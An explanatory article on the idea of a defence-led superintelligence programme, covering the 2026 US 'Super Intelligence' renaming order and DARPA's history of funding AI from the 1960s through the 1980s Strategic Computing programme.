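# Defence-led superintelligence programmes: the security case, DARPA's record and the objections

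## What is a defence-led superintelligence programme?

In a defence-led superintelligence programme, a defence ministry or one of its research agencies would try to build AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, or would pay and direct others to build it. No defence agency has announced one. The idea comes from advisers, researchers and officials who think the technology is too important militarily for private companies to develop on their own. The argument is usually about the United States, because the Pentagon has funded AI research since the 1960s and most leading AI companies are American.

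### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. For example, a single AGI system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and repair its software as well as the firm's staff, and learn a new job about as readily as they do. Superintelligence would be well beyond that level. A chess program beats every human player, but it is not a superintelligence because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would outperform people by as wide a margin in weapons design, code-breaking, persuasion and AI research.

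Definitions of superintelligence differ. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the AI industry usually uses the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. One company founder she interviewed puts the threshold at surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field, while Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written of systems a thousand times more capable than people. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, sets a much lower threshold. It includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever else it can do. The difference matters for defence because a ministry might want only software that does a staff officer's work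 as well as a staff officer does. That would be AGI at most in the sense used here, but it could already count as artificial superintelligence under the bill.

A frontier company is one that trains the most capable AI models, as Google does with Gemini. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files has the model. When Meta published the weights of its Llama models, anyone with enough hardware could run them without going through Meta. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024, started with about 100,000 specialised chips. A government that wanted to control the development of superintelligence would need some control over the weights, the compute and the engineers who know how to train models.

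### Four degrees of state involvement

In the lightest arrangement, the state funds research that other people do. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research since 1958, works this way. A DARPA official picks a problem, sets targets and chooses which universities and companies receive money. The agency pays for salaries, equipment and computing time until the contracts run out, and mostly leaves the method to the researchers. Once the contracts end, a military service or a company has to be willing to pay for the result. A superintelligence programme of this kind might pay several rival teams to build a model that can do scientific research unaided, then drop the weaker teams after a year or two. Each team would probably keep the weights of the model it trained, unless its contract provided otherwise.

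Buying and adapting commercial models differs from running a defence-led programme because the company has already made the large decisions about what to train, how much compute to use and which safeguards to apply before the defence ministry signs the contract. The ministry decides which product to buy, who may use it and which of its own data to connect. It pays for licences, secure hosting and adaptation.

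Much of the Pentagon's everyday AI work is of this kind. Its website GenAI.mil gives staff a specialised version of Gemini, and according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later announced that another frontier company would join. He also gave the head of every service and component 30 days to submit a catalogue of their data, which is something the buyer can contribute to such a deal. More than 1.6 million Pentagon personnel used the site in its first six months, according to the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. A customer of that size can ask for changes to a finished model, as it did with Gemini, but this gives it far less control than deciding what the next model should be.

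In a national project, government officials direct the work, whoever does the technical part. They set the goal and the timetable, choose which companies take part, write the security rules and decide who may see the model weights. The state might pay for the data centres outright, or it might offer land, power and its own data while the companies provide models and engineers. Advocates often compare such a project to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb.

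The United States already has a programme that resembles a national project, the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched in November 2025. Under it, the Secretary of Energy is to join the national laboratories' scientists, supercomputers and datasets into one research system. The plan in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) includes a "closed-loop" platform for AI experiments, in which the results of each experiment guide the choice of the next. But the mission is led by the Energy Department rather than a defence agency, and its purpose is to speed up science rather than to build superintelligence.

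The last possibility is that the state takes ownership of the companies, including their data centres and model weights. It would then make all the decisions that a board and a chief executive make now, including whether to train a larger model, sell access to the public or stop. The state would have to pay for the companies, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation for property that the government takes. It would also have to meet running costs that investors and customers currently cover. A minority shareholding does not amount to this kind of ownership. In August 2025, for example, the US government agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel and got no seat on the board. Even under full state ownership, the engineers could resign.

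These arrangements differ most in who decides whether to build superintelligence at all. Research grants and commercial purchases leave that decision with researchers and companies, although enough money may sway it. A national project moves it to officials. So does state ownership, which also removes the company's option to withdraw. The arrangements overlap, since one company could take a DARPA grant, sell to the Pentagon and join a national project in the same year. State involvement of any degree is defence-led only if a defence agency sets the aim. The Genesis Mission, for example, would be a defence programme if the Pentagon ran it for military ends, even if the laboratories and machines stayed the same.

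### How it differs from ordinary military AI

Armed forces already use a good deal of AI, mostly for specific tasks. The Pentagon's flagship system is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as a platform for command and control, battlefield awareness and combining intelligence. Maven can also be used outside combat. A photograph in GovCIO Media's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation* shows an Alaska National Guard sergeant demonstrating it during the response to storms in November 2025. Drone software that recognises vehicles has an even narrower purpose.

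Such systems raise hard questions, including whether software may choose a target and who answers for a mistaken strike. The distinctive worry about superintelligence is instead loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their intentions. A faulty targeting tool may pick out the wrong building, with terrible results, but its operators can still switch it off.

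A military AI programme is best classed as a superintelligence programme if it trains new models at the frontier and does so to reach ability far beyond the human level across the board. Whether its models are general-purpose is a weaker test, because Pentagon staff use general-purpose models on GenAI.mil for all sorts of work. Offering Gemini to 1.6 million people meets neither condition. A defence agency that paid a frontier company to train its next model, with superintelligence as the stated goal, would meet both, even if it produced no weapons.

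Using a model in more places does not make it more capable, though the two kinds of work may become harder to tell apart as general models spread through military software. A former US military official told Vincent that AI is already interwoven throughout the military's networks, "especially Maven".

### What the US government means by "super intelligence"

The word "superintelligence" has caused confusion since the autumn of 2026. On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). In it he told executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The stated reason, which Giella quotes, is that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the older term came into use.

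The order uses the existing federal definition of AI for "super intelligence". That definition, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. It has no threshold of ability, so it would cover a bank's fraud detector or an email spam filter. The AI industry had already been using "superintelligence" to mean something far more capable. A week before the signing, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described Trump's project as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that some experts find the official term more aspirational than accurate.

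The order changed very little in law. Statutes, regulations, contracts and grants that predate it keep their wording and force until Congress or an agency amends them, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The new name also marks no technical milestone, as Vincent points out.

The order could have larger effects later. According to the privacy lawyer Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, it gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of "super intelligence" and possible changes to the laws that refer to AI. That period ended on 28 November. Any such proposal would need an act of Congress, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, expects Congress to reserve the term for frontier models at or near superintelligence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state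 agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Wiley Rein warns that federal vocabulary may diverge from the wording of state laws and international standards.

For now federal agencies use both "super intelligence" and "AI", sometimes on the same page. In early December, Giella found that the State Department described Pax Silica, its AI supply chain initiative, as a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced Genesis Mission awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, yet half of the 12 Office of Science projects on its list have "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations. The White House has a "super intelligence" competition for children. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that the Director of National Intelligence leads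 a "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary. Giella calls it a task force and notes that its recent output includes guidance on AI compliance.

A federal announcement about "super intelligence" therefore doesn't show how capable a system its sponsors hope to build. The only way to find out is to look at what the money buys. The confusion is greatest in Congress, because the technology Sanders and Casar want to ban has almost the same name that every agency must now use for its ordinary software. They proposed the ban less than a week before Trump signed the order, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) records.

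The Pentagon adopted the new vocabulary on 13 November 2026, when it renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, said its mission was to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority. Under the order's definition, this is a promise to use AI, though it sounds like a plan to build a superintelligence in the research sense.

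The rest of the announcement supports the second reading. In the version in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the office is responsible for putting tools in the hands of soldiers "at speed and scale", and its existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships, including Maven, continue without interruption. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the Pentagon's position was that the renaming had not changed the office's mission. Before the renaming, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office described Stanley's job as speeding up the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI. An office with that task buys and adapts models that others have trained, and it can do its work even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

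However, the office now discloses less about itself than it used to. Vincent found in late November that its redesigned website named only Stanley and his deputy, while earlier versions had listed other officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was directing Maven. This secrecy makes it harder to rule anything out, but the missing details concern who runs the office's existing programmes. Nothing the Pentagon has published about the office suggests that it trains frontier models or plans to.

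## How does DARPA work, and what did it do for early AI?

DARPA provided most of the money for AI research in the United States from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing. DARPA's methods are therefore a natural place to start when asking how a defence-led superintelligence programme might run.

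### A response to Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Four months later, on 7 February 1958, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, or ARPA. The Pentagon added "Defense" to the name in 1972, making it DARPA. The agency first worked on space technology, missile defence and solid rocket fuel, according to its annual financial report (DARPA, 2024). Most of the space work soon passed to NASA, the civilian space agency, and ARPA moved towards research that was too speculative for the armed services to pay for.

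McElroy kept the agency separate from the services' research organisations. The advantage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), is that DARPA need not wait for a formal military requirement, the detailed specification that a service writes before it buys a weapon. It could therefore fund research that led to the internet, which the navy would not have written a specification for in 1962.

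DARPA now gives its mission as "to create and prevent technological surprise". Preventing surprise means finding out what is possible before a rival demonstrates it, as the Soviet Union did with Sputnik. Creating surprise means giving American forces something their opponents have not prepared for. Superintelligence would plainly fit both aims. But DARPA could serve this mission by showing early on whether such a system was feasible and leaving others to build it, which is roughly how it treats most technologies.

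### The life of a programme

A DARPA programme usually starts with one programme manager. The agency hires these managers for three to five years, mostly from universities and companies, and about a quarter leave each year. Joshua Elliott, a physicist who held the job from 2017 to 2023, says in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that the biggest part of the interview is a practice pitch for a programme. Once hired, the manager develops an idea, often a different one, and pitches it to the agency's leaders.

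The leaders test the pitch with a short list of questions. *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* (Zoldi, 2026) reports the version that DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, gave in a speech. The manager must explain without jargon what the programme is trying to do, how people do it today, what new technical insight would improve the approach, and which measurements would prove the idea right or wrong. The questions go back to George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s and whose original list also covered what the work would cost and who would care if it succeeded.

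If the leaders approve, the manager gets a budget and publishes a call for proposals. One of Elliott's programmes aimed to build AI that could understand a small human team well enough to coach it. He divided the work into three parts and looked for outside groups to do each. Some groups built the AI agents and others studied the psychology of teams. One separate team built a test environment inside a video game, designed the experiments and did the evaluations, so the groups building the agents did not assess their own work.

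DARPA managers have unusual freedom in choosing among proposals. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic research, officials must send proposals to panels of outside experts and mostly follow the panels' rankings. A DARPA manager may ask for such reviews but can ignore them, though the agency's leaders must approve the final choice. This makes it easier to back an idea that most experts dislike, but it also makes funding depend heavily on one person's judgement. The Congressional Research Service notes complaints that managers recruit their successors from the same networks and that rapid turnover leads the agency to repeat old work.

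DARPA supervises projects closely once funding starts. Elliott describes meetings of up to 200 people every six months, working-group calls five times a week and visits where the manager spends a whole day reviewing one team's work. The manager sets milestones before the programme begins and can recommend stopping funding if teams miss them. Most projects last three to five years in any case.

Winchell said in GovCIO Media's *DARPA Chief Outlines Unmanned Military Tech Advancements* (2025) that about 70% of programmes miss their targets, and gave the example of Liberty Lifter, a cargo seaplane that DARPA cancelled after deciding that it would cost too much to build. The figure is hard to interpret, because a manager who sets very ambitious targets will miss more of them. Elliott says that few programmes fail to produce anything useful. He also describes a kind of failure that is important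 for AI, in which developments outside a programme make its work unnecessary even though its teams have not failed at their task. Over four years he spent $10 million to $12 million on specialised software for extracting causes and effects from text, and then replaced it with an adapted large language model, which worked as well or better at the first attempt.

When a DARPA programme succeeds, a military service or company still has to take over the result, a step DARPA calls transition. DARPA says it funds only proof-of-concept prototypes that others can develop, not the construction of operational systems. Finding a recipient can be harder than the research. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed between 2010 and 2014. In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), GAO reported that it could not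 reliably measure how many had transitioned, because DARPA defined and recorded outcomes inconsistently. It then examined ten programmes closely and found that the most important factors in transition were existing demand for the technology and a link to a subject DARPA had supported for years. GAO recommended that DARPA review its transition plans regularly and train its managers better, but the Pentagon declined.

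This division of labour suits aircraft better than AI models. A prototype seaplane is a long way from a fleet, so the air force would have years to decide whether it wanted one. With superintelligence, DARPA would have to settle who controlled the weights before the programme started, because even the prototype would be superintelligent.

### Size and budget

DARPA is small for its reputation. In 2024 it had about 250 government employees, including nearly 100 programme managers who oversaw about 300 projects. Winchell counted more than 280 programmes a year later. Congress gave the agency $4.322 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, and the president has asked for $5.039 billion for 2027, according to DARPA. The 2026 budget would average about $15 million per programme across 280 programmes. Each of the largest frontier AI companies spends more on compute in a year than DARPA's entire budget.

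DARPA has no laboratories of its own. According to estimates compiled by the Congressional Research Service, about 62% of the research money it committed in fiscal 2020 went to industry, 18% to universities and 11% to the government's own researchers. The rest went mainly to non-profit bodies and federally sponsored research centres. To train a frontier model, DARPA would have to pay for other organisations' engineers and data centres, or become a very different sort of agency.

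### The office that paid for AI

ARPA came to AI through a large computer that the Air Force no longer needed. It took over the machine in 1961 and started a small programme on command and control, which means gathering information from a battlefield and sending orders back. In October 1962 it hired J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist from the military contractor BBN, to run what became the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). Licklider thought that commanders would never get much from computers until people could work with them directly, typing a question and getting an answer within seconds. He broadened the programme from command and control to computing in general.

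AI fitted easily into this broad plan. Licklider argued in 1964 that AI was a key to advanced command-and-control systems, and he and his immediate successors used this argument to support work on language, pattern recognition, theorem proving and robots. According to the National Research Council, researchers could regard the first 10 to 15 years of this funding as "essentially unfettered by immediate applications". At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for instance, ARPA paid for Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to share one computer. About a third of the project's $2.3 million annual budget went to AI, with few specific objectives.

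Most of the money went to a few institutions. MIT and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, later Carnegie Mellon University, already had small AI groups. Stanford became a third centre after John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", moved there from MIT. In 1965 IPTO increased Stanford's allocation, which paid for better computers and five large team projects. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon later wrote that support on this scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

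IPTO in the 1960s did not work like DARPA today. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), by the historian Thomas Haigh, describes large contracts awarded on a handshake, without formal competition or any promise of particular results. Licklider taught at MIT before he joined ARPA, where he sent MIT a great deal of money. He then returned to MIT to run Project MAC, and later went back to ARPA for a second term. Haigh finds this "a little too cozy by modern standards" but calls the early results in computing spectacular, including computer graphics, shared computers and the network that grew into the internet. In May, DARPA revived the IPTO name for the office that now handles much of its AI research, in a deliberate reference to this period (DARPA, 2026).

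The most ambitious of the AI projects was probably Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) began building in 1966. The stated aim was a machine that could gather and pass on information in a hostile environment, but SRI built a wheeled cart with a camera that moved boxes and went through doorways in a few specially prepared rooms. To do this it needed to see, plan and act, and SRI had to invent much of the software. Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, described each action by the conditions that had to hold beforehand and the facts it would change. To push a box into the next room, for example, Shakey had to be beside the box and the door had to be open. The program searched for a chain of actions that led from the current situation to the goal, and planning software still uses versions of this idea.

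Shakey was useless as a military scout. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), who had worked on DARPA's AI programmes, describe it in *DARPA's Impact on AI* as a first attempt at a complete intelligent system. They say that DARPA backed away from that goal once it understood how difficult it was, and instead funded vision, language, reasoning and planning as separate problems.

### Speech Understanding Research

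Speech was one of these separate problems, and ARPA ran it more strictly. In 1971 a study group led by Newell set targets for a five-year programme, Speech Understanding Research. By 1976 a computer was to understand connected speech from several cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an error rate below 10%. Only errors of meaning counted, so a misheard word was not an error if the computer still carried out the right request. The system could take a few times longer than the speech itself, on a computer far faster than those then in use. ARPA spent about $15 million in total on several groups, including Carnegie Mellon, BBN and SRI.

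One of Carnegie Mellon's systems, Harpy, met the targets. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misunderstood about 5% of its test sentences, which were requests to search a collection of documents. Its designers managed this by limiting what a speaker could say. They built a single network containing every permitted sentence and its likely pronunciations, and the program searched it for the path that best matched the sound. BBN's system allowed much freer phrasing and understood fewer than half of its test sentences.

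DARPA did not fund a follow-up. The researchers could say they had met the agency's 1971 targets, which allowed a restricted grammar and assumed a faster computer. A sceptical official could answer that Harpy was slow on real machines and that a soldier under fire would not stick to permitted sentences. *AI winter*, an archived encyclopaedia article, lists the programme among the field's setbacks and refers to DARPA's "frustration" with Carnegie Mellon between 1971 and 1975, although Harpy passed its test in 1976. The dispute was about whether the targets had described anything the Pentagon could use. A superintelligence programme would have a worse version of this problem, because there is no agreed test for superintelligence.

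The research proved useful later. In *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, Alspector and Dietterich count probabilistic modelling for speech recognition among the main lines of work the agency supported. Harpy borrowed from an earlier Carnegie Mellon system that modelled speech using probabilities, an approach that came to dominate the field for decades. DARPA deserves only part of the credit, because industry also funded speech research and many of the ideas came from statisticians and engineers who did not think of themselves as AI researchers. DARPA returned to speech in the 1980s as part of Strategic Computing, its next large attempt at machine intelligence.

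### The Mansfield Amendment and George Heilmeier

During the Vietnam War many members of Congress thought that the military had too much influence over university research. In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield secured an amendment that barred the Pentagon from funding any research without a "direct and apparent" relationship to a specific military function. Congress loosened the wording the next year to allow research that the defence secretary thought had a potential relationship to such a function.

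Historians disagree on how much the law did. Haigh dates the restriction to 1973 and links it to a wider shift in which the NSF took over more basic research and DARPA's grants came with "more strings attached". But the strict 1969 wording was in force for only a year, and the cuts that AI researchers remember came in 1973 and 1974. The amendment probably mattered most as a warning. DARPA's officials knew that Congress might ask how a theorem-proving program helped the army, so they began putting that question to researchers beforehand.

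Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who became DARPA's director in 1975, insisted on proposals with a definite aim and a way to measure progress, and found little of either in the AI laboratories' requests. Licklider, then in his second term at IPTO, had to explain the change to researchers who were used to the old approach. Heilmeier wanted them to work on tasks such as reading Morse code through noise, picking out key words in speech and interpreting sonar signals. These were real military problems, and some AI researchers took them up, but they were much narrower than the general intelligence the laboratories had set out to build.

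The change hurt the best-known laboratories. SRI's AI group was heavily criticised when its sponsor's expectations shifted, although its work on planning and vision proved durable. But the field as a whole kept growing. Haigh found that the main American computing society's special interest group on AI had 1,241 members in 1973 and about 3,500 in mid-1978, a period that popular histories describe as an "AI winter". Membership is a rough measure, since joining a society costs little and membership figures don't track research budgets. Haigh accepts that the elite laboratories may have suffered while interest spread elsewhere. Still, his figures make it hard to argue that early AI depended entirely on DARPA's support.

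### How much credit does defence money deserve?

Defence money was the main reason early AI grew as large as it did, but it contributed less to the field's ideas. The field began without ARPA. It was launched at a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which the Rockefeller Foundation supported with $7,500 and researchers from IBM and Bell Laboratories helped to organise. But the Air Force had already paid for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw that proved theorems in logic and that many people regard as the first successful AI program. The Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network and a distant ancestor of today's AI models.

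It is hard to see who else would have paid for the expansion after 1962. An internal IBM report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, and the company's interest cooled. The NSF made few grants for computing research then. Haigh repeats a claim that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, and the National Research Council finds that the federal government supplied the vast majority of university research funds in computing. The Council's chapter on AI relies largely on published accounts, the laboratories' own reports and interviews with their leaders. Those leaders had good reason to favour the funding, but the point about its scale does not depend on their opinions.

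It is much more doubtful whether the military purpose helped. Military agencies supplied about 80% of all federal research and development money in the 1950s, so almost any expensive American science had a defence sponsor. The historian Paul Edwards argued in *The Closed World* that ARPA drew AI into a Cold War project of defending the country with high technology, and that concerns about command and control shaped Licklider's vision. Haigh sees the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of the Pentagon's money to their own obsessions. He quotes Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, as saying that if AI was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master".

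Edwards is persuasive about why the Pentagon funded the research, and Haigh about what the researchers did with the money. If both are right, the 1960s are good evidence that a defence agency can build up a research field by giving able people computers and time. They are weaker evidence that a programme can succeed when officials choose the goal and direct the work, because ARPA did very little of that in its most admired years.

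Generous funding did not bring researchers close to general intelligence either. In 1960 Simon predicted that machines could take over every human function in organisations in much less than 25 years. ARPA then gave his university and its rivals far more money than they had expected, but in 1985 machines were still far from being able to do this.

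## What happened when DARPA tried to build machine intelligence in the 1980s?

Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on Strategic Computing, a programme to build machines that could see, understand speech, plan and give expert advice. It is the closest precedent for a defence-led superintelligence programme, because DARPA tried to push all of computing towards machine intelligence under a single plan. The programme produced some useful technology, but no machine that could think as people do.

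The fullest account is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA commissioned the history, gave Roland and Shiman only some of the records they requested, and stopped funding them before they had finished. A new office director feared that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one against it.

### The plan of October 1983

DARPA wanted machine intelligence because American forces relied on computers to hold out against larger armies, and the programs of the time followed fixed logic that could fail when an enemy did something their designers had not foreseen. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) gives the example of a radar in a recent conflict that was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The other side, which had the same radar, sent its aircraft in groups of four that split up in four directions as they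 came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four. The fix was simple, but it took several days because programmers at home had to write and test it and someone had to fly the new software out.

DARPA concluded that it needed computers able to adapt to surprises by themselves. The example only partly supports this, since faster software updates in the field would also have shortened the delay. The plan had a harder case in defence against nuclear missiles, where DARPA expected commanders to rely almost completely on automated systems because they would have so little time to react.

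Congress worried more about Japan. In 1981 the Japanese government had announced the Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer for AI, and many legislators feared that the United States would lose computing to Japan as it was losing memory chips. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford researcher whose work DARPA had long funded, warned of this in a book he wrote with Pamela McCorduck and in testimony to a House committee. A senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, to spend substantially more than the $50 million he was requesting for the first year.

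Cooper and Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, went to Japan and decided that the Japanese were far behind in AI and had taken the wrong technical path. Cooper still presented Japan as a threat in public. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told Roland and Shiman, and he said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument. His private assessment proved more accurate than his public one. Japan ended the main project in 1992 without having produced a commercial success.

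The plan arranged the research in layers. Networks and shared equipment were at the bottom, then microchips, then parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors working at once. Above them were vision, speech, the understanding of ordinary language, and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, such as "if fuel pressure drops while the pump is running, suspect a stuck valve".

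Three military applications were at the top of the programme: an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, planning software for naval commanders and a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle for the Army. DARPA expected these to "pull" the technology forward. The vehicle, for instance, would need better vision, which would need faster computers.

The targets were far beyond what anyone could do at the time. The vehicle was to travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules, applying 7,000 a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. An earlier draft by Kahn had proposed "super intelligent computers", though he meant a family of very fast machines for running AI programs, not superintelligence.

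DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. The yearly budgets Roland and Shiman report for 1984 to 1988 add up to only about $455 million, partly because some of the microchip work moved to another agency.

### Kahn against Cooper

Strategic Computing was Kahn's idea. He had helped design the internet's basic protocols, and he thought that microchips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress if DARPA paid for it. He expected useful applications to follow, but could not say which or when. He liked to compare research to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who could hardly have described the American West before they crossed it.

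Cooper had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and wanted DARPA to work more with industry. Members of Congress and their aides had told him privately that he would need to show a clear benefit to justify a request for $600 million or more. He therefore wanted named military systems, delivery dates, and measurements of progress along the way.

Cooper's version won. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined DARPA from Xerox, rewrite the plan around the applications. Kahn agreed to add the dated milestones Cooper wanted, on condition that the report named no author. Kahn asked specialists around the country where their fields might be in five or ten years with enough money, and DARPA turned their answers into timelines running to 1993.

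The two men's ideas did not fit together well. The applications depended on technology that researchers had yet to invent, but Cooper could not win Congress's support for a programme whose applications would start years later, so all the work began at about the same time. A contractor had to design a vehicle around a vision system that did not exist, or use what was already on the market. Success depended on what a July 1983 draft called "technological breakthroughs", and nobody could schedule those. Conway, Cooper and Kahn all left during 1985, before anyone had decided how the applications would incorporate the research results.

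### Pilot's Associate

The Air Force's application was meant to act as an extra crew member. Five expert systems would watch the aircraft's condition, assess threats, plan the mission, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. According to the Good Science Project, a non-profit that studies research funding, DARPA awarded Lockheed $13.2 million for an air-to-air version and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million for an air-to-ground version. Both companies agreed to cover half the development costs because they thought the work would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

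Lockheed demonstrated its system in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. It diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. But it needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight. The developers were not worried, because they had not used the fastest machines available and expected much faster ones by about 1990. The Air Force was pleased and hoped that within three years it would have a system that could help fly missions. After a second successful demonstration in November 1989, which used less reliable sensor data, the Air Force moved on to developing the system for conditions closer to battle.

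Speed turned out to be the easier problem. The expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice because each was designed for a different aim. Lockheed's engineers added a model of the pilot's plans and goals, which the software used to choose among the suggestions. They had no similar solution for recognising certain manoeuvres and predicting where the aircraft would end up, which a fighter pilot's assistant must do to be useful.

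By 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach the cockpit. Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, the Air Force officers in charge, wrote that the programme "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". They did not consider this a failure, because the application was supposed to show researchers what was missing. This fairly describes Cooper's strategy, but it is hard to see how any application could have failed by that standard.

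### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The Army had not asked for a self-driving vehicle. Kahn had first suggested an underwater one, but the Navy was already doing secret research on that. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official who organised the applications, asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He found their answers too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them". After the researchers objected, he accepted a slower schedule, which they still thought was too hard to meet.

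In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a 42-month, $10.6 million contract. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. Martin built an eight-wheeled vehicle almost three metres wide, with a video camera on top. The software searched each image for the edges of the road, calculated a centre line and steered along it. In May 1985 the vehicle covered 1,016 metres of paved road in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. It steered by its camera for 870 metres and by stored estimates for the rest.

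DARPA's autonomous vehicle later performed better. In the summer of 1987 it drove across open country, avoiding gullies and rocks on a route its software had chosen from a digital map. According to Roland and Shiman, no autonomous vehicle had done that before. By November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on the road and steered around plastic bins.

But the vision software was unreliable. It sometimes lost the road because of shadows, dirt tracked onto the surface, or low autumn sun on the pebbles in the tarmac. The Maryland researchers wrote one program for flat ground and another for hills. The hill program failed on curves, and another that could handle curves ran too slowly. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance software worked on roads but not in a car park.

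The schedule left little time to fix this properly. DARPA kept adding demonstrations, and Kelly invited the press to watch. Martin's engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration, so they could rarely lend the vehicle to university researchers with risky ideas, although that had been one of its purposes. In November 1987 Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, told a review panel that the project was "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase alone. The Army had shown little interest in the vehicle, and one officer complained that it would be an easy target because it was so large, slow and white.

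DARPA had also paid Carnegie Mellon to build Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van that carried its computers and the graduate students who programmed them. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second, which was acceptable because the team didn't have to demonstrate it to Congress. In 1988 one of the students, Dean Pomerleau, trained a small neural network to steer, using about 1,200 simulated images of roads. The network learned from these examples, so nobody had to write rules describing the edge of a road. In 1995 a successor that combined this approach with a simple model of the road steered a later Navlab for 98% of a drive across the United States. DARPA's robot-car races of the 2000s, the Grand Challenges, built on this work.

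### Battle Management

The Navy's application was the most successful of the three. DARPA put computers in a room near the operations centre of the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor and fed them the same data the fleet's staff received. Naval officers tested the software while the contractors were still writing it, and told them what to change.

The first expert system tracked the condition of the fleet's ships and helped to assign them. If a destroyer broke down before an exercise, for example, planners could use the system to look for a replacement with the right equipment. They could ask it questions in ordinary English, using a vocabulary of about 5,000 words that included ships' names and naval terms. By 1987 the software had cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to 90 minutes, according to the Good Science Project. This figure is more convincing than most laboratory results because it comes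 from the fleet's own headquarters and data.

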